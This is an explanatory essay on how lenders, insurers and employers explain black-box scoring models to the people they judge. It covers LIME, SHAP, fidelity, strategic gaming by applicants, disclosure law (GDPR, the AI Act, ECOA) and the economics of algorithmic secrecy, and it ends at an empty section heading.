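# Explaining opaque decision models to the people they judge without inviting gaming

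## How opaque models are explained, and why people act on the explanations

Lenders, insurers, employers and public agencies use statistical models to score people, and they act on the scores when they grant a loan, set a premium or pick a candidate for interview. Many of these are black-box models: their workings are too complex, or too closely guarded, for the people they affect to follow. The decision-maker, meaning the organisation that runs the model and acts on its outputs, therefore tends to explain a score with something simpler than the model. People who receive an explanation may change what they do because of it, sometimes in ways the decision-maker would welcome and sometimes in ways it fears. Two fields of research bear on the problem. Explainable machine learning supplies methods for producing explanations. Strategic classification, which joins learning theory to game theory,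 studies models whose subjects alter their features in response to the model. (A feature is any input to a model, such as income or age.)

Suppose a bank refuses a loan to a woman who earns £30,000 a year, missed a card payment two years ago and has used 80% of her card limit. The bank's model put her chance of repaying at 0.62, and the bank lends at 0.65 or above. If she asks why she was refused, the bank could give her the full model, but she could do little with it. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) notes that a modern neural network can have more than ten million parameters. The bank could instead give her a simple formula that roughly reproduces the model's scores, or list the features that counted most against her. It could also give her a counterfactual explanation, which names a change that would have led to approval.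 In the paper's example, an applicant who earns £30,000 would have got the loan on £45,000, with everything else about the application unchanged.

Wachter and colleagues see explanations as a way to help people act. They separate three things a person may want, some of which the law supports in some places: to understand a decision, to contest it, or to get a different one next time. Each purpose requires different information. To contest a bank's refusal, an applicant needs to know which facts about her the score depended on, so that she can check those instead of everything the bank holds on her, and complain if it has her income wrong. To get a different answer next time, she needs to know how the model would score her if her circumstances changed. An approximation of the model can be good enough for contesting the refusal but useless for working out how to change the result.

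### Global surrogates, LIME and SHAP

A surrogate explanation is a simpler model that someone fits to a black-box model's outputs and offers as an account of it. A global surrogate covers every applicant at once. The Society of Actuaries, in *Surrogate Models*, describes the fitting in three steps, with car insurance pricing as its example. The analyst trains the black-box model, then runs a second set of records through it and keeps the predictions, and finally trains an interpretable model to reproduce those predictions. The interpretable model may be a short decision tree or a linear formula. For the bank it might be

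score = 0.70 + 0.004 × income in £1,000s − 0.10 × missed payments − 0.002 × percentage of card limit used

which gives the woman 0.56, against the black-box model's 0.62. Records of who actually repaid play no part in the last step, so the formula is evidence about the bank's model and only indirectly about borrowers. The idea is old. Craven and Shavlik, in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, grow a decision tree by querying a neural network. Their program, TREPAN, generates artificial cases wherever the tree needs more evidence, and they cap the number of branching points so that people can read the result.

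Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, designed LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) to fit a surrogate around a single case. For the loan, LIME makes several thousand altered copies of the woman's record, obtains the black-box model's score for each, and gives less weight to copies further from the original. It then fits a linear formula to the weighted scores, using only a few features. It chooses the simple model g to minimise L(f, g, π) + Ω(g), where f is the black-box model, π is the weighting by distance, L is the weighted squared error of g against f, and Ω is a penalty for complexity. The woman would see a short list of features with a number beside each.

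It is hard to choose how far from a person's record the explanation program should look. Wachter and colleagues compare the problem to telling a driver which way is north. Pointing is enough for a short trip, but on a longer one, a road that starts out heading north may double back. They draw a curve with a single input and fit straight lines to it over narrow and wide ranges. Some of the lines slope in opposite directions, although they all describe the curve at the same point. A person who wanted a score of −10 and trusted the narrowest fit would change the input to a value where the true score is 91.5. Ribeiro and colleagues accept that there may be no faithful linear explanation if the model bends sharply even close to the case being explained. They suggest measuring how well the explanation fits altered copies of the record and showing the user the result.

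SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), introduced in Lundberg and Lee's *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), divides the gap between the average score and one person's score among that person's features. Suppose the average applicant scores 0.80, the woman scores 0.62, and we consider only two features, her income and the missed payment. If the analyst reveals her income first, the expected score drops from 0.80 to 0.76, and the missed payment then lowers it to 0.62. If the analyst reveals the missed payment first, the score drops to 0.74, and income accounts for the remaining 0.12. Income lowers her score by 0.04 in one order and 0.12 in the other because the model deducts extra for the combination of her income and the missed payment. SHAP averages over all the orders, giving −0.08 for income and −0.10 for the missed payment, which add up to the gap of −0.18. Lundberg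 and Lee prove that this is the only additive division that matches the person's score, gives nothing to absent features, and never lowers a feature's share when the model comes to rely on it more.

A SHAP figure compares an applicant with the average applicant and does not give the effect of a change. In a linear model with independent features, the attribution for a feature is w × (x − average x), where w is the model's weight on the feature and x is the applicant's value. An applicant with exactly average income therefore gets an income attribution of zero, however strongly the model rewards extra income, and might conclude that earning more would be pointless. In *Explanation Design in Strategic Learning*, Vo, Chau and colleagues (2026) complain that such attributions offer so little guidance on action that it is hard even to model what people will do with them.

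### Fidelity

All these methods approximate, and the usual measure of how well is fidelity: how closely an explanation reproduces the outputs of the model it explains. When the outputs are scores, analysts commonly use R-squared,

R² = 1 − Σ(surrogate score − model score)² ÷ Σ(model score − average model score)²

where the sums run over a set of applicants. An R² of 0.9 means that the surrogate captures 90% of the variation in the model's scores. *A Unified Approach to Extract Interpretable Rules from Tree Ensembles* (2024) lists the unexplained fraction of variance and the mean squared error among the common choices. When the outputs are decisions, fidelity is the rate of agreement. *Extracting PAC Decision Trees from Black Box Binary Classifiers* (2024) defines it as the number of examples on which the explanation and the black-box model give the same answer, divided by the number of examples.

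Fidelity measures how closely a surrogate's predictions match those of the model it explains. Craven and Shavlik measured it separately from accuracy, which compares predictions with what really happened, because a surrogate can match a bad model perfectly. Fidelity is the measure that matters to anyone who wants to know how the bank will treat her.

These averages can still mislead. If the bank approves 90% of applicants, a surrogate that approves everybody agrees with the model 90% of the time but is wrong about every applicant the bank refuses. A high R² can also mislead, because small errors in the score can flip decisions for applicants close to the cutoff, and one overall figure can hide a surrogate that is right about some features and wrong about others. Both measures also depend on whose records the analyst uses. Past applicants are the natural choice, but a person who acts on an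 explanation changes their own data, perhaps to values for which the bank has few records and nobody has checked the surrogate's fit.

Low fidelity also hurts people who want to contest a decision. *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (2026) puts this objection most strongly, arguing that anyone who challenges a LIME or SHAP explanation is challenging only an approximation, built by a different system using different logic, and not the model itself. That seems too sweeping when the explanation leads someone to a factual error in her file, because correcting the file corrects the input to the real model. The objection is stronger when she disputes the reasoning. She might show that a weight in the approximation is absurd, and the bank could truthfully reply that its model contains no such weight.

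### Benefit minus cost

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) gives the standard account of how people respond to a rule they can see. It begins with a finding that children from homes with many books tend to do well at school. If a school selected pupils by the number of books in their homes and parents found out, they could fill an attic with unread books.

Their model is a game with two moves. The decision-maker first commits to a published rule f, which accepts or rejects people. Each person then sees the rule and may change their features from x to x′, at a cost c(x, x′). The decision-maker applies the rule to the changed features but counts the result as correct only if it matches the right answer for the original ones. Lending to a bad risk who altered his file is therefore an error, and a good rule has to anticipate such changes.

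The person weighs benefit against cost:

u(x′) = b(f(x′)) − c(x, x′)

where b is what the decision is worth to that person. The best response is the x′ that makes u largest, and it may well be to change nothing. Hardt and colleagues code acceptance as +1 and rejection as −1, so that a switch is worth 2, and a rejected person moves only if the cheapest acceptable x′ costs less than 2. It follows that people whom the rule already accepts stay where they are. The others go just far enough to cross the decision boundary (the set of inputs at which the decision flips) or do not move at all, since a change that stops short costs something and gains nothing. This is why Yan and Zhang (2022), in *Margin-distancing for safe model explanation*, locate the risk of gaming among people close to the boundary.

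All of this assumes that people know the rule. The woman at the bank has only an explanation. In Vo and colleagues' version of the model, she calculates her payoff using the surrogate, but the black-box model determines the outcome. Suppose the loan is worth £900 to her and cutting her card use from 80% to 35% of the limit would cost her £400. The linear formula above puts her new score at 0.65, exactly the cutoff, so she expects to gain £500 and cuts her card use. If the black-box model responds less to card use than the formula does and gives her 0.64, she has spent £400 and doesn't get the loan.

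### Gaming, improvement and what people can change

Many changes make a person more creditworthy, but Hardt and colleagues in effect assume that none do, because they treat the correct decision about each person as fixed before anyone responds to the model. Gaming means changing a feature to get a better decision without changing the quality that the model is meant to predict. An applicant games a credit model if he borrows £3,000 from his brother, leaves it in his account until the bank has checked the balance, and then gives it back. Improvement means changing a feature in a way that also changes the quality. An applicant who pays off a credit card out of her wages has lower monthly bills and is more likely to keep up with a new loan.

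Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, draw nearly the same line. They treat gaming as making oneself look more eligible than one is, and they exclude both becoming more eligible and avoiding an unjustified refusal. The second exclusion matters for lending. A reliable tenant with little credit history who takes out a card just to build a record has hardly changed her habits, but she may only be correcting the model's mistake about her.

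Some researchers simplify by sorting features instead of actions. In *Shaping Human-AI Interactions to Provide Improvement Pathways and Balance Competing Objectives* (2026), each feature belongs to either a gaming set or an improvement set, and the procedure holds the gaming features at their old values when calculating whether a person's true quality has changed. This makes the computation tractable but fits credit less well, because one feature can serve both purposes. A bank balance rises by the same £3,000 whether the applicant saved the money or borrowed it from his brother.

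A changeable feature is one that a person can alter within the relevant time, with some effort or expense. A fixed feature is one that she cannot, such as her age or the payment she missed two years ago. Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022), in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust*, include these limits in the definition of recourse, a person's ability to get a better decision through changes open to her. They allow her to move only a limited distance from her present features, since income, for example, cannot double in a reasonable period. They also add constraints for features beyond her control, and list gender, age group and location. Location is debatable because people do move house, and whether a feature counts as fixed depends on the time and money a person has. Cofone and Strandburg conclude that nobody can game a feature that is impossible or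 far too difficult or expensive to change. However, they cite research in which some people misreport such traits, so whether a feature is fixed in practice also depends on how well the decision-maker can check it.

The bank's conflict comes from the features that applicants can change. Suppose it tells every applicant it refuses that an average balance of £2,000 over three months would have led to approval. One applicant saves the money and becomes a better risk. Another borrows it and repays it the day after the bank's loan arrives. The explanation is equally true and useful for both. Making it vaguer would make it harder to fake a good application, but the saver would no longer know what to aim for. The bank usually has to write the explanation before it knows which kind of applicant will read it.

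## What must be disclosed, and to whom

The bank cannot always settle this conflict by keeping quiet, because in many places the law gives refused applicants a right to some explanation. The main rules are the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's AI Act and, in the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The explanation requirements in these laws don't mention surrogate explanations or gaming, so a decision-maker must infer from more general wording whether an approximation is enough and whether information may be withheld because people might exploit it.

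### The GDPR and the *Dun & Bradstreet* ruling

Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a computer alone makes a decision that seriously affects them. The automatic refusal of an online credit application is one of the regulation's examples. In its 2023 *SCHUFA* ruling, the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score can itself count as such a decision if the lender relies on it heavily, so a company that only sells scores may also owe an explanation.

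The Court of Justice of the EU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) is the leading ruling on what the explanation must contain. A mobile phone operator had refused CK a €10-a-month contract because Dun & Bradstreet's automated assessment rated her a poor credit risk. Dun & Bradstreet gave her a score and told her that it had weighted certain socio-demographic data equally. The score suggested that her credit was very good, so it did not explain the refusal. An expert appointed by the Vienna court thought that CK needed her own data, the mathematical formula, the value given to each factor, and the ranges of data that receive the same value. The expert also thought she should get a year's worth of scores calculated by the same rule, so that she could check what Dun & Bradstreet told her.

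The Court of Justice asked for something shorter and plainer. CK is entitled to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, in a form that she can understand. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step would be concise and intelligible. She must be able to see which of her data the company used, and the complexity of the model is no excuse for failing to explain it. The judges added that it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result, but they left that for the Vienna court to decide. The explanation is meant to let people use their GDPR right to contest automated decisions, which they cannot do without understanding the reasons for them.

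This leaves some room for approximation. The explanation has to be simpler than the model, but it must describe the model the company really used. The bank's linear formula might well pass as a rough guide to which facts counted against the woman. But if the bank also uses the formula to tell her that cutting her card use to 35% of the limit would get her the loan, when the real model would still refuse her, it has misdescribed the procedure it applied. The Court of Justice of the EU did not set a minimum fidelity, so national courts will have to decide how much error is too much. The bank can avoid this problem by computing the counterfactual on the black-box model itself, changing only her card use and reading off the new score. It would probably also have to list the data it used, since a single counterfactual leaves most of them out.

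Dun & Bradstreet had argued that trade secrets excused it from telling CK anything more. Austrian law supported this argument because it denied access, as a rule, whenever access would compromise a business secret. The Court ruled that EU law does not allow such a general exclusion. A company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which must then weigh both sides' interests case by case and decide how much the person may see. The balancing should not leave the person with nothing.

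The judgment does not discuss gaming, but a bank could raise it indirectly. EU law protects information as a trade secret if, among other things, it has commercial value because it is secret. A scoring rule that stops predicting well once applicants know it would seem to qualify. The bank could also argue that gaming harms other borrowers, who pay for the extra defaults. It would have to make either argument to the authority or the court, which could ask whether applicants can actually game the features in question (Cofone and Strandburg think that for some features they plainly cannot). EU or national legislation may also restrict the right to an explanation to protect the rights of others, if the restriction is necessary and proportionate, but the bank cannot create such a restriction itself. An explanation of how different data would have changed the result, the one form the judges singled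 out as possibly sufficient, is also the form a gamer would find most useful.

### Article 86 of the AI Act

The GDPR right covers decisions that a computer makes alone. If a loan officer reads the score and then decides, the applicant may need the AI Act's *Article 86*, which covers decisions that an organisation bases on a high-risk AI system's output. It applies to most of the uses listed in the Act's Annex III. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a summary by the law firm Cobalt, gives recruitment and creditworthiness assessment as examples from that list. The applicant can ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on her and she considers that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights.

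An approximation should satisfy this wording more easily than it satisfies the GDPR, as long as it gets the main elements right. A bank could say that the score led the officer to refuse, and that the missed payment and the high card use lowered the score most. Fear of gaming is not a ground for refusing to answer, because exceptions have to come from EU or national law. Article 86 does not apply where another EU law already provides the same right.

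Article 86 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the Act, came into force on 27 July, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. It postpones the first three sections of the Act's Chapter III, which contain most of the duties concerning high-risk systems. For the uses in Annex III, those sections now apply from 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in a different chapter and the amendment does not change it, so its date stands. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* warns companies in general terms against assuming that every deadline has moved.

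The right may still have little force before December 2027, because Article 86 covers only high-risk systems and the provision that classifies systems as high-risk is in one of the postponed sections. The European Parliament and Council also rewrote a transitional rule, so the Act now applies to operators of high-risk systems that were in service before the new date only if the design changes significantly from that date on. Read literally, this exempts every credit model that a bank is running today, at least until the bank redesigns it. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. A court might prefer a reading that gives Article 86 some effect in the meantime. A lender that wants to be safe would answer requests now, but an applicant in 2026 has a much stronger claim under the GDPR if her refusal was automatic.

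### Refusing credit in the United States

American lenders have explained refusals for decades. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require a lender that turns down an applicant to send a notice that either states the specific principal reasons or tells her that she can ask for them. Saying that she failed to reach the qualifying score is not enough. The official commentary on Regulation B requires the reasons to describe accurately the factors the lender actually considered or scored, but the lender need not say how or why a factor counted against her. The commentary also suggests that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help. These rules cover only credit, so any duty on insurers and employers to explain other decisions comes from other laws.

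Under the commentary, a lender that uses a scoring system may choose its reasons by comparing the applicant's points on each factor with the average for all applicants, or for those who only just passed, and reporting the factors on which she fell furthest short. Like SHAP, this method measures her against other applicants. It suits an old-fashioned scorecard, which gives separate points for each factor. When a black-box model deducts extra for a combination of factors, the lender has to estimate how much each one lowered the score, and different methods of estimating can put the reasons in a different order.

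An approximation can therefore be good enough for a US notice if it identifies the right factors, even when its numbers are poor. If it names a factor that the model hardly used, the notice is inaccurate. Under the commentary, the lender also may not leave out a principal reason, even one that applicants might exploit. In practice, the lender reveals very little that applicants could exploit. Our applicant would learn that her card use counted against her, but not that 35% of the limit would have been low enough. Some of the reasons on such notices also concern things that no applicant can change.

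*Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator of consumer lending, stated that lenders had to give specific reasons even when their algorithms were too complex for them to identify those reasons accurately. A note in the circular added that methods like LIME and SHAP only approximate a model, that lenders had to be able to check the accuracy of the approximation, and that this might be impossible for the least interpretable models. The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* records that the Bureau withdrew the circular on 12 May 2025. WBK's *Federal Regulatory Developments*, a law firm's summary, mentions several withdrawn items on refusal notices and complex credit models.

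The Bureau does not appear to have issued a replacement. That fits the policy described in CU Times' *CFPB Withdraws Guidance on Noncitizen Borrowers Under ECOA* (2026), which is to avoid non-binding guidance that the Bureau considers unnecessary or burdensome. The withdrawal leaves the duty to give reasons in place, since the Bureau itself regards guidance as generally non-binding and unable to create rights, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *CFPB Rescinds Dozens of Regulatory Guidance Documents in Major Regulatory Shift* (2025). When it withdrew separate guidance on non-citizen borrowers in January 2026, it stressed that consumers kept their rights under federal law and that lenders gained no immunity. Regulation B's commentary therefore still requires accuracy. But lenders have lost the plainest official statement that they must check an approximation before relying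 on it, and the Bureau is also cutting back enforcement.

### What a regulator should ask to see

A refused applicant needs a short account of her own case. Regulators look more for patterns across thousands of cases, such as whether a lender turns down more people from one ethnic group than their records justify, and they can demand material that applicants never see. Under the GDPR, a data protection authority can obtain any information it needs for its work, and its staff are bound by professional secrecy even after they leave. The amended AI Act lets public bodies that protect fundamental rights obtain documents through the authority that supervises the system, and that authority must ask the company for them if necessary. A court usually considers a single dispute. It can examine the secret material itself and give the applicant some or all of it if she needs it to exercise her rights.

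Even with full access, a regulator may find a model as hard to follow as an applicant would. Blattner, Nelson and Spiess (2024), in *Unpacking the Black Box*, ask what a regulator in that position should demand. In their setup, the regulator can understand only a linear surrogate explanation with a handful of features. The regulator first chooses which features the explanation will use and what weight each must have. The lender may then use any model, however complex, whose explanation has those weights.

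The lender responds by doing what the regulator asked on the features in the explanation and whatever it prefers everywhere else. The regulator controls only what the explanation covers, so a great deal depends on the choice of features. The obvious choice is the set that loses the least information about the model overall. Write f_L for the model that the lender would prefer, x_S for a person's values on the chosen set of features S, and β for the weights. The regulator would then pick S and β to minimise

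average of (f_L(x) − β·x_S)²

This is a demand for the highest possible fidelity, and Blattner and colleagues call the result an agnostic explainer, because it takes no account of what worries the regulator. They prove that the regulator does better with a targeted explainer. If f_R is the model that the regulator would prefer, it should minimise

average of (f_L(x) − f_R(x) − β·x_S)²

Once the regulator has set the weights, the lender uses f_L(x) − β·x_S, which is its own preferred model with the regulator's correction. The regulator's loss is the distance between this model and f_R, which is the quantity in the second formula. The best explanation therefore uses the features that best predict where the lender and the regulator disagree, even if they explain little of the model as a whole.

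Blattner and colleagues illustrate this with two features, a past default and a home-equity credit line (a loan facility secured on the borrower's house). Lender and regulator agree about defaults. The lender treats the credit line as a good sign, which it is in normal times. The regulator worries about downturns, when people with such credit lines are more likely to default. To put numbers on this, suppose the lender's score starts at 0.80, loses 0.30 for a past default and gains 0.10 for a credit line, while the regulator would rather subtract 0.10 for the credit line. Half of all applicants have a past default, a fifth have a credit line, and the two are unrelated. An explanation based only on defaults has an R² of 0.93 against the lender's model, far better by the usual measure than the 0.07 for one based only on credit lines, but it covers the feature on which the two sides already agree.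 The regulator could use it to force all scores down a little, and the lender would still reward the credit line. With the second explanation, the regulator can set the weight on the credit line to −0.10 and get exactly the model it wants.

To test the theory, Blattner and colleagues took about 300,000 US credit files of people who opened a credit card in 2012. They trained a complex model (boosted decision trees using 518 variables) to predict who would repay over the next two years, and tested it on files they had set aside. The imagined lender cares only about accurate prediction, while the regulator also wants a smaller difference between the average scores of minority and other applicants. The researchers inferred minority status from names and addresses, and the lender's model could not use it. Each explanation used five features. The table shows the results if the lender approves everybody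 whose predicted chance of repaying is at least 85%. The approval gap is the approval rate for non-minority applicants minus the rate for minority applicants.

| What the regulator imposes | Approval gap (percentage points) | Prediction error (mean squared) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4.55 | 0.0934 |
| Agnostic explanation | 0.87 | 0.1025 |
| Targeted explanation | 0.04 | 0.1031 |
| Simple five-feature model, with the lender's weights | 1.79 | 0.1103 |
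| Simple five-feature model, with the regulator's weights | 1.00 | 0.1142 |

Even the agnostic explanation removed about four-fifths of the gap. The targeted one removed nearly all of it, with a very small further loss of accuracy. The targeted explanation relied more on how people use credit and how much they can get, and less on records of late payment, which predict default well but are less closely related to the difference between the groups. Both explanations also led to more accurate predictions and a smaller gap than forcing the lender to use a model simple enough for the regulator to read in full.

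In a second test, the regulator wanted scores that would stay accurate in a downturn, and targeting made hardly any difference. The prediction error in the downturn was 0.1555 with the targeted explanation and 0.1564 with the agnostic one, compared with 0.1778 when the regulator imposed nothing. Much the same features predict default in general and default in a downturn, so the two methods chose similar ones. Targeting seems worth the effort mainly when the regulator's concern depends on different features from the score.

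The theory also implies that the regulator should insist on a simple model when the disagreement between the two sides is harder to summarise in a few features than the regulator's own ideal model is, for example because their interests have very little in common. The results also depend on the regulator knowing what to look for. An explanation aimed at racial disparities could easily fail to reveal that a lender overcharges the elderly. The files came from borrowers who were not reacting to disclosures by the regulator or the lender, so the test cannot show how well either explanation would work if borrowers tried to game it.

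### Confidential audit

A decision-maker that worries about gaming may therefore prefer to show its model to a regulator and tell the public nothing. Blattner and colleagues study this kind of private disclosure. It works well against gaming, because applicants won't borrow £3,000 to inflate their bank balance in response to a report they have never seen. The regulator can ask for exact cutoffs and weights that would be risky to publish. The regulator can also act earlier than any applicant. *Regulating Algorithms* (Gillis, Nelson and Spiess, 2025) distinguishes checks before a model is trained, between training and deployment, and after deployment. A check between training and deployment can stop a bad model before it is used to refuse anyone, whereas duties to explain a decision help only people whom the model has already affected.

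Such an audit does not help the woman with the score of 0.62. The auditors may find that the model is accurate and treats groups evenly, even though her file lists as missed a payment that she made on time. She is the person most likely to spot the mistake, but nobody has told her that the payment mattered. The audit also does not help someone who would have saved £2,000 if he had known that it would get him the loan. A targeted explanation might not help either of them, because the regulator chose its features to detect a difference between groups, not to show anyone how to get approved.

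A confidential audit cannot legally replace an explanation, because the rights in the GDPR, the AI Act and Regulation B belong to the person affected by the decision. When the Court of Justice of the EU requires trade secrets to be disclosed to an authority or a court, the purpose is to decide how much that person may see.

Auditors can, however, check what the bank tells its applicants. A decision-maker also has reasons to make its explanations flattering, and most applicants can't test them. CK had grounds for suspicion only because her good score did not fit with the refusal. An auditor with access to the model could sample the bank's refusal letters, change each applicant's record as the letter recommends, and see whether the model then approves the loan.

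## Judging whether secrecy would prevent gaming

Showing a model only to auditors prevents gaming if applicants have no other way to learn what the model rewards. Many governments and companies go further and argue that almost any disclosure would ruin their models. In *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy*, Cofone and Strandburg (2019) set out this argument and examine when it holds.

### The case for secrecy

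The argument for secrecy is most convincing for tax audits. The US Internal Revenue Service scores tax returns to choose which to audit, and keeps the formula and the scores secret. If it published the formula, people with low scores would learn that they could cheat with little risk. Learning where auditors don't look mainly helps people who want to cheat, whereas an applicant who learns what a bank looks for may become a better borrower.

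Lenders and insurers also argue for secrecy. When the Consumers Union, an American consumer group, tried to obtain the scoring models of AIG, Liberty Mutual, Nationwide and State Farm, the insurers won by arguing that the models were trade secrets and that confidentiality served the public. A lender can add that gaming harms honest borrowers. Suppose people with two credit cards have repaid more reliably than people with one. The bank can use that fact as long as few applicants know about it. Once many know, people who are unlikely to repay take out second cards, and the number of cards stops predicting repayment. The bank must then charge everyone more or turn away more good borrowers.

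Automation makes gaming more damaging because a weakness in a model affects every application it scores, not just the few that one gullible loan officer handles. An interviewer who notices that all the candidates have started wearing suits can stop giving credit for suits, but a model goes on scoring people in the same way until somebody changes it. Many models also draw on shopping or social media habits, which are easy to change and have no obvious connection with the outcome.

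### Which features people could game

Cofone and Strandburg reply that harmful gaming requires several things at once. The rule must rely on proxies, which are features that stand in for something the decision-maker cannot observe, such as whether a person will repay. People must be able to change the proxies for less than the decision is worth to them. The change must also leave the underlying quality as it was. A bank can turn these conditions into four questions about each feature:

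1. Can applicants change the feature, or falsify the record of it, before the bank decides?
2. Would this cost them less than the loan is worth, counting any other features they must change with it and the time they must keep it up?
3. Would they still be bad risks afterwards?
4. Would disclosure tell them something they could not have guessed?

Disclosing a feature is dangerous only if the answer to all four is yes. The third answer is no if the change makes people better borrowers, or if they were good borrowers whom the model had underrated. For the bank in our example, the answers might look like this:

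| Feature | Can applicants change it cheaply and in time? | Would they still be bad risks? | What would they learn? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment missed two years ago | No | Does not arise | Nothing they can use |
| Income, confirmed by the employer | Seldom | No, if the rise lasts | The exact cutoff |
| Percentage of card limit used | Often | No if they repay the debt, yes if they move it to a lender the bank cannot see | The exact target |
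| Average balance over three months | Yes, by borrowing | No if they save the money, yes if they borrow it | The exact target |
| Number of cards | Yes | Yes | That it matters at all |

The bank can talk freely about the first two features, but it has good reason to keep quiet about the number of cards. Most applicants can guess that card use and the bank balance matter, so the risk with those is in telling applicants exactly how much to change them.

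Uncertainty deters gaming because people discount a benefit they may not get. A woman who would spend £400 on cutting her card use to get a loan worth £900 won't bother if she thinks it has only a one-in-three chance of working, because the expected benefit is £300. The same uncertainty can deter an applicant who would have paid off his debt out of his wages, so the bank discourages some real improvement along with the gaming.

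It is almost always safe to reveal which outcome a model predicts. Cofone and Strandburg imagine a parole board that wants to know who will commit a violent crime but uses a model that predicts rearrest for any offence. Prisoners who learn of this choice cannot exploit it, because the board controls it, but they and the public can object to it. It is also usually safe to show people their own data and where it came from. Most applicants cannot hack into a credit bureau to change its records, but they may spot mistakes in them.

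Cofone and Strandburg sometimes understate the risk of gaming. They argue that complex models are hard to game because people would have to understand how the features combine and then change several of them together. But a counterfactual explanation removes that difficulty by giving people a combination that works. They also point to Canadian banks, which disclose how they assess mortgage applicants, and see no gaming there because they think nobody can game income, employment or liquid assets. But the applicant who borrowed £3,000 from his brother gamed his liquid assets. Cofone and Strandburg consider only what people could do, whereas a later field experiment in Kenya measured what people did.

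A more persuasive argument concerns the decision-maker's motives. A decision-maker that uses weak proxies faces a real threat of gaming, but it also has an interest in hiding how weak they are. It could instead pay for better proxies, such as a year of bank balances. If a bank says that applicants would game a feature, an auditor should ask why the bank relies on it.

### When a firm gains from publishing its rule

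A firm may do better by publishing its rule even if people then game part of it. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2020) show this with a model of hiring in *Algorithmic Transparency With Strategic Users*. The firm pays a fixed wage and wants talented workers, but it cannot see who is talented. It can see only two features. The first is causal, such as a degree, which makes people more productive and is easier for talented candidates to get. The second is only correlated with talent, such as wearing glasses, which doesn't affect productivity and which anyone can easily start doing.

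If the firm keeps its rule secret, candidates know that degrees matter but cannot guess which correlated feature it uses, so they can only decide whether to get a degree. If it publishes the rule, everybody puts on glasses and the feature becomes useless. This is the most extreme version of what defenders of secrecy fear. Wang and colleagues then look for stable outcomes (Nash equilibria), in which neither the firm nor any candidate could do better by changing only their own behavior. The firm therefore considers how candidates will respond when it chooses whom to hire.

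Some invented figures show how the argument works. Half of the candidates are talented. A talented worker is worth £48,000 a year to the firm, and an untalented one is worth nothing. A degree adds £12,000 to either worker's value, and the wage is £30,000. 80% of talented candidates and 20% of untalented candidates wear glasses. A degree costs a talented candidate £15,000 and an untalented candidate £35,000.

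Under secrecy, the firm hires the people who wear glasses. A talented candidate already has an 80% chance of a job. A degree would make the job certain, but the extra 20% chance is worth only £6,000, which is less than the degree would cost her, so she doesn't study for one. The others would gain £24,000 from a degree, which is also less than it would cost them. Out of 100 candidates, the firm hires 40 talented people and 10 others, and makes 40 × £48,000 − 50 × £30,000 = £420,000.

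After disclosure, everyone wears glasses. The average candidate without a degree is worth £24,000, so the firm would lose money by hiring at random and hires only graduates instead. A degree now gains a talented candidate £15,000 after its cost, while anyone else would lose £5,000 by getting one. All 50 talented candidates therefore get degrees, and the firm hires only them. Each is worth £60,000 with a degree, so the firm makes £1.5 million. It also judges every candidate correctly, compared with 80% under secrecy. Disclosure helped because glasses no longer gave talented people a reason not to get a degree.

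Disclosure leaves candidates worse off. Under secrecy, a talented candidate could expect £24,000 (80% of the wage) and an untalented one £6,000. After disclosure, a talented candidate keeps £15,000 and an untalented one gets nothing.

Other costs lead to different results. Each pair of figures in the table gives the result for 100 candidates under secrecy and then after disclosure. The candidates' gain is their wages minus what they spend on degrees.

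| Cost of a degree (talented / others) | Firm's profit | Candidates judged correctly | Candidates' gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| £15,000 / £35,000 | £420,000 → £1,500,000 | 80% → 100% | £1,500,000 → £750,000 |
| £15,000 / £28,000 | £420,000 → £600,000 | 80% → 50% | £1,500,000 → £850,000 |
| £32,000 / £35,000 | £420,000 → £0 | 80% → 50% | £1,500,000 → £0 |
| £3,000 / £5,000 | £1,020,000 → £600,000 | 80% → 50% | £1,100,000 → £2,600,000 |

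In the second row, disclosure leads everyone to get a degree, and the firm hires them all. It can no longer tell who is talented, but it earns more because the whole workforce is more productive. In the third row, a degree costs more than a year's wage even for the talented, so nobody gets one. The firm stops hiring because it can no longer use glasses as a clue. In the last row, everyone would get a cheap degree anyway, so disclosure only deprives the firm of a useful clue. Wang and colleagues also find that both sides gain over a range of moderate costs if talented candidates have only a small cost advantage and a degree adds enough to productivity.

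Disclosure can benefit a firm more when glasses are a better guide to talent, which is when the firm might expect to need secrecy most. Suppose a degree costs talented candidates £8,000 and is still out of reach for the others. If 70% of the talented wear glasses (and 30% of the others), a degree improves a talented candidate's chances by 30 percentage points, worth £9,000. She gets one even under secrecy, so disclosure makes no difference. If 80% of the talented wear glasses, the degree is worth only £6,000 to her, so she doesn't get one under secrecy and the firm gains by disclosing.

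The result in the first row depends on what people do under secrecy. With the same costs, there is a second stable outcome in which the firm hires only graduates and all the talented candidates get degrees, so publishing the rule would change nothing. Wang and colleagues assume that candidates settle on the outcome without degrees because both types prefer it. *Algorithmic Transparency with Strategic Users*, the version published in *Management Science*, reports that the main findings hold in several extensions of the model. Disclosure may help a bank if it can observe a behavior, such as saving steadily for a year, that makes repayment more likely and is easier for good borrowers than for bad ones. If the bank has only correlated features, it is closer to the firm in the third row.

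### How a hidden rule can backfire

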